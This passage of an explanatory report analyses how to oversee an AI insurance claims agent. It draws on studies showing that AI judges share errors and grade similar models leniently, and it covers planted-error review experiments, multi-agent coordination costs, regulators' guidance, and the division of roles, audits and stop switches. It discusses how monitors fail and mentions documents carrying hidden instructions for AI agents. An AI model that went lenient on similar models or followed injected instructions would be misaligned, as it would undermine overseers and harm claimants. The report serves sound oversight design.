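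The researchers also simulated hiring by separate employers with the same job description, each of which ranked applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that increase is appropriate, because good judges should agree that an unqualified applicant is unqualified. But an applicant whom one model underrates may also get little help from applying elsewhere, and a customer with an unusual but honest claim could have the same trouble with every insurer.

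Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models grade models similar to themselves more leniently. They measured similarity by how much two models' answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine models judged written answers from other models without seeing the correct solutions. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

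All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, and the effect remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This gives the insurer a reason not to use a model from the claims agent's family to evaluate the claims agent.

They then compared 130 models and found that those with higher scores made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since a very accurate model will be marked wrong mostly on questions where the official answer is wrong. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not establish what causes the similarity. If the trend continues, though, the insurer's checkers could become more alike as they become more accurate, and the insurer would need the formula to find out which effect was larger.

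Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies. Chen tested newer ones and again found that models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different companies. The average correlations were 0.53 and 0.46 on a mix of easier questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on harder ones.

### Adding more checkers

If two checkers share many errors, a designer might add more checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct.

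The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation],

where *k* is the number of judges. Nine judges provide 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would provide only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

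The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

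Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too. But on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges still provided only about 2.7 votes. Kohli tested only tasks with a few fixed answers, so the number might differ for reviews of long documents.

Kohli's panel took a majority vote, whereas the insurer holds a payment if any checker objects. Under the insurer's rule, an extra checker can't let more bad claims through, but it can hold up more honest ones. How many more bad claims it stops depends on how often it catches one that all the other checkers missed, which the correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't measure.

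Suppose three checkers each miss 50 of the 500 bad claims, and any two of them share 21 misses. The third checker might catch all 21 claims that the first two missed, or none of them. The correlations between pairs are the same in both cases, so the insurer would have to test all three checkers on the same claims and count the bad claims that all three miss.

Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about seven. The exact gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but shared failures also exceeded the prediction on harder mathematics problems and on programming.

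The form of the question also mattered. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, nearly every question had at least one model that answered it correctly. When Chen had the models write their own answers instead, every model failed on the same 10 questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a group of checkers look safer than it is, because a model can sometimes guess the right answer. An insurer's checker that only chooses between paying and refusing a claim can guess too, but it can't guess the correct reason for a refusal.

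When models were similar in quality, combining answers from different models still worked better than combining repeated answers from the same model. In Chen's test, with three answers in each group, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When the models differed in quality, a majority vote among three usually did worse than the best model alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

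### A second review of the same document

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a task closer to the insurer's, in which one model reviews work that another model produced. The work consisted of 30 texts in Korean, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten sets of conditions. The reviewers were the same Claude model, two of Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

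In the main comparison, each reviewer saw only the finished work. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

The result may reflect GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than the benefit of using a different model. To test this, Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 documents for which no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cheapest Gemini model did no better than the original model at reviewing. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one.

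The mixed pair also shared many misses. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 54. The false-agreement formula gives a correlation of about 0.31, close to the figures from Gorbett and colleagues even though the task was quite different.

Song is unusually open about problems with the data, and some of them affect the headline result:

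- Song excluded one run of same-model reviews because 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. They might not have been genuine model output.
- The remaining same-model records have no raw output to check them against. Song calls them unverified.
- Fourteen sessions with the other models failed, and Song left them out.
- A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords in Korean. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have given Claude too little credit.
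- The 56.7% came from one of the better combinations of runs. Across the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.
- GPT-5.4 worked through a tool that could read files in its folder. Song has no record of which folder that was, so it might have contained the answers, although none of GPT-5.4's comments mentions them.

Even if the results are taken at face value, the best combination missed 43% of the planted errors. Song's experiment gives the insurer a reason to try a capable model from another company as its checker, but not to rely on it. The experiment provides more direct evidence than Waites's study, which had no comparison group.

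### What coordination costs

Adding an agent also adds messages, waiting and chances for misunderstanding. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured these costs in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. A single agent attempted the tasks, and so did four kinds of team:

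- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** A lead agent divides the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised.** The agents debate until they reach a decision.
- **Hybrid.** A lead agent directs the others, who can also message each other.

Centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. Independent teams succeeded 17.0% of the time in Minecraft, compared with 56.8% for single agents, a relative loss of 70.0%. Across all teams and tasks, the average was a loss of 0.3%.

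The financial questions had parts that agents could research at the same time, such as company filings and news reports. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three steps. In a centralised team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Similarly, the insurer might gain from using a team on an injury claim with medical, police and engineering reports, but lose time using one on a cracked windscreen.

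The researchers gave single agents and teams about the same total computing budget, so each team member had less to work with. This makes the comparison fair, but the insurer's situation is different because it could keep the claims agent's budget the same and pay extra for a checker.

Teams took between 58% and 515% more steps than a single agent, and centralised teams took 285% more. If handling a claim cost the insurer five cents in computing, a 285% increase would add about $1,400 a day for 10,000 claims, far less than the $58,000 a day that a second checker with a correlation of 0.36 would save. For a task worth only a few cents, the added cost could exceed the entire benefit.

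Mixing models did not reliably help either. In a small test on web research, centralised teams of stronger and weaker models averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher.

#### What "17 times" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate, from the text that the agents produced, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. They don't count wrong answers, so they don't show that a central checker prevents three quarters of them.

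The difference in wrong answers was far smaller. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%. The independent teams were also a weak comparison, because nobody compared their answers before combining them. The lead agent in a centralised team both divided the work and checked it, so we can't tell how much of the centralised teams' advantage came from checking.

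#### How well the results predict

The researchers built a formula to predict a system's success rate from the model's ability, the task and measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on combinations they had not used to build it, while a simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The measures of coordination therefore added very little, and error amplification had no clear effect of its own once the formula included the other measures.

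The formula was better at ranking the structures than at predicting scores. It correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the unseen combinations, but these came from the same six sets of tasks. For each of three newer models, it wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would do best.

Kim, Gu and colleagues say their most robust finding is that extra agents bring little or no gain once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The statistical support is weaker than this suggests. Their stricter test supported the unsurprising result that systems do better on tasks a single agent already does well, but not the result that extra agents help less on those tasks. The 45% threshold did predict the outcome in 94% of cases on two of the six sets of tasks, so it may still be a useful rule of thumb.

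It would be a poor rule for the insurer, though. If the claims agent refuses no valid claims, it already decides 99.5% of claims correctly, far above 45%. But its few errors still cost $100,000 a day, and a benchmark that counts every task equally gives no extra weight to expensive mistakes.

### Why a task score can't measure accountability

All these experiments record whether an answer was right, and some also record what it cost. Suppose two insurers' systems each decide 99.5% of claims correctly. They would get the same score even if one kept the evidence for every refusal and an outsider could overturn its decisions, while the other deleted its records and its operator could overrule the checker whenever payments fell behind schedule.

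The researchers also controlled every agent in every team. A higher score for centralised teams therefore gives the insurer a reason to consider a checking role, but it is not evidence for or against giving that role to an outside firm.

The false-agreement formula has a similar limit. It treats an auditor who misses a bad payment the same as one who notices it and keeps quiet. A better model could help the first auditor, but the second needs better incentives, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

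An outside firm that rented the insurer's model and used it the same way might miss 41 of the same 50 bad payments, so its signature would be weak evidence that the payments it passed were sound.

An experiment on accountability would need to measure other outcomes. Researchers could ask outsiders to reconstruct a sample of refusals from the records, or test whether a checker would approve a payment it had stopped if managers ordered it to. They could also measure how long a customer took to get a wrong decision reversed. A system might do well on all of these tests and still pay too many bad claims.

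## Drawing the boundaries for an insurance claims system

Researchers have rarely measured whether an outsider can stop or overturn an AI system's decisions, but insurance supervisors already ask insurers about this. Supervisors let each insurer decide how to divide the work, but some legal duties apply regardless of the division.

### What insurance supervisors ask for

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) promotes consistent supervision across the EU. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These include motor claims systems. The Opinion adds no new requirements. The insurer is responsible for every AI system it uses, including those it buys. Its board is responsible for the overall use of AI, its compliance and audit staff check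 that this use is lawful, and its actuaries control the systems in their own area. The insurer may outsource some oversight work if the parties are independent of each other, but it remains responsible for that work.

EIOPA suggests an outside audit as a possible remedy when a supplier's intellectual property rights prevent the insurer from examining an AI system properly, but it doesn't require outside audits of AI. It also accepts that nobody can fully explain how some image-processing systems reach their results, and allows insurers to compensate with measures such as more human oversight. A model that judges photographs of dents could be one of these systems.

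EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) reports that European insurers mostly built their own AI systems, preferred simpler and more explainable ones, and usually kept a person involved. An agent that settles 10,000 claims a day is therefore more automated than most of their systems were in 2025.

In the United States, the states supervise insurance. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance*, the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance (2025) reminded insurers that all insurance laws, including those against unfair trade practices, apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings the state regulators together, is drafting a common set of questions, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. The questions cover how an insurer assesses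 a system's autonomy and reversibility, whether a person is in the loop, how the insurer finds errors, and whether the system's testers are independent of its developers. The supplement lists claims and fraud as separate areas of use.

Twelve states have been trying out the questions. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating or a new law, and that regulators planned to consider adopting it at their fall meeting. It has two weaknesses for accountability. Insurers set their own criteria for which models are high-risk, although regulators can ask how they chose them. The answers are also confidential, so customers can't use them to judge whether an insurer refuses claims fairly.

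### Seven roles

The table applies the three criteria to the insurer's system. The choices are judgements based on the evidence so far, and no supervisor prescribes them.

| Role | Timescale | Information | Verification burden | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Seconds; the insurer can correct errors until it pays | Needs the claimant's documents; has no access to payment tools | Low | A module | Anyone can compare the result with the document |
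| Recommending a decision | Seconds; a wrong refusal can do lasting harm within days | Needs the documents, policy and claims history; doesn't see suspect lists or payment targets | Low for an expired policy, high for a disputed dent | A module of the same agent | It works at the same speed and from the same file |
| Enforcing payment limits | Milliseconds; the last chance to stop the money | Needs the amount, payee, limits and approvals; doesn't see documents or arguments | Very low | A module of ordinary code, controlled by finance | It must act quickly and never make exceptions |
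| Checking evidence | About a minute, before payment | Needs the original documents and policy; doesn't see the recommendation at first | Medium to high | A separate agent, controlled by compliance | It should reach its own verdict |
| Searching for missed fraud | Weeks or months | Needs police and industry data, which it keeps from the claims agent | High | A separate team | It holds secrets and makes accusations |
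| Hearing appeals | Days or weeks | Needs the whole file and the customer's new evidence | High | A separate team, then an outside body | The insurer gains from refusals |
| Auditing the whole | A year, with samples in between | Draws its own samples of payments and refusals without warning | High | An outside organisation | The insurer shouldn't certify itself |

The document reader turns invoices, forms and photographs into fixed fields. In Reid and colleagues' example, a claims-triage agent passes on the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents instead of a paragraph of prose. If the date is missing, the next step can detect the empty field and request the date, whereas it might guess if it received a paragraph without one. The document reader has no access to payment tools because a stranger, or a stranger's AI agent, may have hidden instructions in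 a document.

Early mistakes tend to go uncorrected. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. If the reader gets 1% of amounts wrong, 100 claims a day will have a wrong amount, so the checker should open the original invoice and not rely on the fields.

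The claims agent recommends whether to pay, but it can't release money, and a person confirms every refusal. Dividing the agent further would add handoffs without giving any part different information. The payment code needs to track what the insurer has already paid on each claim, because a $5,000 limit on each payment wouldn't stop an agent from getting a $12,000 bill paid in three parts of $4,000. Finance controls the limit so that the claims manager can't raise it to clear a backlog.

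The evidence checker records a verdict before it sees the claims agent's recommendation. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that agents that vote should not see each other's answers until they have given their own. The checker should run on whichever capable model lets the fewest bad claims through when paired with the claims agent in a test on old claims.

If the two agents' errors had a correlation of 0.36, the checker would stop about 29 of the 50 bad payments a day. If it also held 1% of the 9,500 valid claims, people would have 574 cases to examine each day, made up of 124 held payments and about 450 refusals. Ten reviewers can carefully examine 800 cases a day, so they would have time for another 226, such as the largest payments and a random sample.

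About 21 bad payments a day would still get through, roughly one in every 450 payments. Finding one by inspecting random payments at $300 each would cost about $135,000 and recover $2,000. The fraud team therefore has to look for patterns across garages and months. It can refer a suspicious bill to a person without giving the claims agent a reason. But if it referred every bill from one garage, the agent could work out that the garage was under suspicion, so the team should also refer some bills at random.

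For appeals, a team inside the insurer can correct obvious mistakes within days, and an outside body can decide the cases that remain in dispute. Both need to know which parts of the file are evidence and which an AI system wrote. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling generated material separately from verified material. Otherwise a reviewer might read the claims agent's summary, "the dent is old", as if an assessor had written it.

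The auditor looks for failures that no single role would notice. Every agent may do its own work correctly while nobody checks the result against the original task, which Reid and colleagues call a task verification gap. A claim could pass the reader, the claims agent, the checker and the payment limit, and the customer could still be waiting for the money six weeks later because each handoff put the claim in a different queue.

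### When the criteria conflict

Suppose the insurer makes its checker stricter and tells the reviewers to accept its verdicts. The system now stops ten more bad payments a day but also refuses 95 valid claims. The insurer's payments fall by $210,000 a day, and its accounts don't separate the $20,000 saved on bad payments from the $190,000 it owes to honest customers.

A check on payments has to be fast and close to the payment system. A judgement about whether the insurer refuses too many valid claims has to be independent of the people who benefit from refusing them. One check can't do both jobs well. An outside firm that examined every payment in advance would be expensive and would delay honest customers. If the insurer's own module judged the refusals, the insurer could rewrite the module whenever it disliked the result.

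The conflict disappears once the insurer decides whether to release a particular payment separately from whether its payment rules are fair. An internal check can answer the first question in seconds by applying fixed rules to the claim. The second question concerns thousands of claims. An outside auditor can answer it from a sample and, with a regulator's backing, make the insurer change the rules.

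The second check can be fairly inexpensive because it doesn't need to cover every claim. With the stricter checker, the insurer refuses about 584 claims a day, or 11,680 over 20 working days. About 1,900 of these, or 16%, are valid. An auditor who drew 200 refusals at random would expect to find about 33 valid claims. Suppose the insurer had told its regulator that only 5% of its refusals were wrong. If that were true, the auditor would expect to find about ten, and chance could hardly explain finding 33. At half an hour per file and $50 an hour, the sample would cost $5,000 a month. The auditor has to sample refusals, because a sample of payments would never include a valid claim that the insurer had refused.

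Limiting the information reviewers can see can also increase the burden of verification. Reviewers work faster if the claims agent marks the relevant evidence, but the marks also direct their attention. The insurer can show reviewers the marks but withhold the agent's recommendation. On a random tenth of cases, reviewers could start from unmarked documents so that managers can check whether the marks are misleading them. If a marked case takes two minutes and an unmarked one takes six, ten reviewers could still examine 2,000 cases a day.

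Some decisions can't be divided like this. Suppose the fraud team needs six weeks to investigate an injury claim, but the claimant needs $3,000 of treatment this week. The insurer should give priority to preventing the harm that is harder to undo. It can recover from losing $3,000 more easily than the claimant can recover from six weeks without treatment, so it should pay for the treatment and continue the investigation.

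### Changing one assumption at a time

**Payments become reversible.** Suppose the insurer could recall any payment within 30 days. Reid and colleagues list this kind of cancellation window among the controls for recovering from errors. The evidence check would no longer have to finish before payment, so the insurer could pay at once and have a separate team, or even an outside firm, check the claims overnight. The 95 honest customers whose payments the checker would have held would get their money on time. If the insurer recovered 95% of the money from the 29 bad payments the check identified, it would lose $2,900 a day.

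The payment limit would stay where it is, because it adds almost no burden and a thief might empty the account before the recall. Appeals would also stay where they are, because recalling payments doesn't help a customer who never received one.

**The checker gets the same evidence as the claims agent.** If the checker could also see the agent's notes and recommendation from the start, the main reason for making it a separate agent would disappear, and the checker could become a module, perhaps still running on a different model.

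The insurer should test this change before making it. If the insurer also ran both roles on the same model and the correlation between their errors rose to 0.80, the checker would stop nine bad payments a day instead of 29, which would cost the insurer another $40,000 a day. The fraud team would stay separate in any case, because the insurer couldn't show the police list to the claims agent.

**A claim becomes easy to verify.** If every car kept a tamper-proof record of the date, place and force of each impact, ordinary code could settle most disputes about dents in a second. For these claims, the evidence check would become a module, and the insurer would need the separate checking agent only for injuries and other losses the record didn't cover. The auditor could rerun the code on all 10,000 claims a day instead of drawing a sample.

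An outside supplier could run the code too. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that a company can let others submit inputs or receive results through a limited interface while keeping control of the evidence, review and sign-off. The insurer could therefore buy the impact analysis but would still make and defend the refusal. Fewer customers would appeal, though some would still dispute what an exclusion means or whether the record is accurate.

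The final appeal and the audit stay outside the insurer under all three changes, because they were not put there for reasons of speed, information or effort.

### What the three criteria leave out

The three criteria describe the work but do not account for who profits from it. The insurer gains $2,000 when it wrongly refuses an average claim and loses $2,000 when it wrongly pays one. It therefore has a strong reason to look for wrongful payments but, apart from its reputation and the threat of penalties, little financial reason to look for wrongful refusals. An insurer that separated its roles only by these criteria could become very good at finding wrongful payments and still miss wrongful refusals.

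They also omit the power to stop the system. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on December 4 that the proposal would require insurers in the state to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. An insurer would be wise to have such a mechanism even if the proposal is not adopted, because a checker that notices a fault and can only send an email about it offers little protection.

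Staff will hesitate to press a switch that stops everything, because it would delay about 9,550 payments a day, particularly if they aren't sure that anything is wrong. Smaller switches are more practical. Compliance could have people review all refusals for a day, and the fraud team could freeze payments to one garage. Restarting should need the approval of someone whose targets don't suffer during the pause.

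A legal duty can require a boundary even where the criteria give no reason for one. EIOPA expects a data protection officer to verify that AI systems handle personal data lawfully, even if the officer and the compliance staff work at the same pace from the same records. The law can also limit what a boundary achieves, since the insurer stays responsible for a supplier's mistakes.

Customers also need a way to challenge a decision. EIOPA expects insurers to provide one and considers their existing complaints procedures normally sufficient. It also expects insurers to explain in simple language, when customers ask, how AI influenced decisions that materially affected them. A complaints procedure can correct a misread date quite well, but it is less convincing when a customer complains that the insurer refuses too many doubtful claims, because the same insurer decides the complaint.

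Many customers won't appeal. If 5% of the 1,900 people wrongly refused each month appealed and won, 95 would get their money and 1,805 wouldn't. Appeals therefore can't replace the audit. When the auditor finds a faulty rule, the insurer should reopen every refusal that depended on it, whether or not the customer appealed.

### A case where the criteria are equal

Suppose the insurer is deciding whether its own staff or an ombudsman (an independent official who settles complaints) should hear final appeals. Either would read the same file, spend half an hour on it and answer within ten days, and their mistakes would be equally hard to detect. Under the three criteria, the insurer has no reason to involve the ombudsman, and Armesto and Kolb would expect the split to add only overhead.

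But the insurer keeps $2,000 each time its staff uphold a refusal of average size. Suppose 100 appeals a month are close enough that a fair reviewer would decide about half for the customer. If the insurer's staff decided only 30 for the customer, the insurer would save about $40,000 a month. Nobody could prove bias from any single file, since each decision would be defensible. A more capable AI model wouldn't solve this, because the insurer could choose which defensible interpretation of the policy the model applied.

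The audits in Gujarat suggest that the worry is realistic and that the ombudsman has to be independent in practice as well as in name. The insurer must not be able to choose who hears a case, hold back part of the file or ignore the decision. If insurers pay for the service, their fees should not depend on whether they win or lose.
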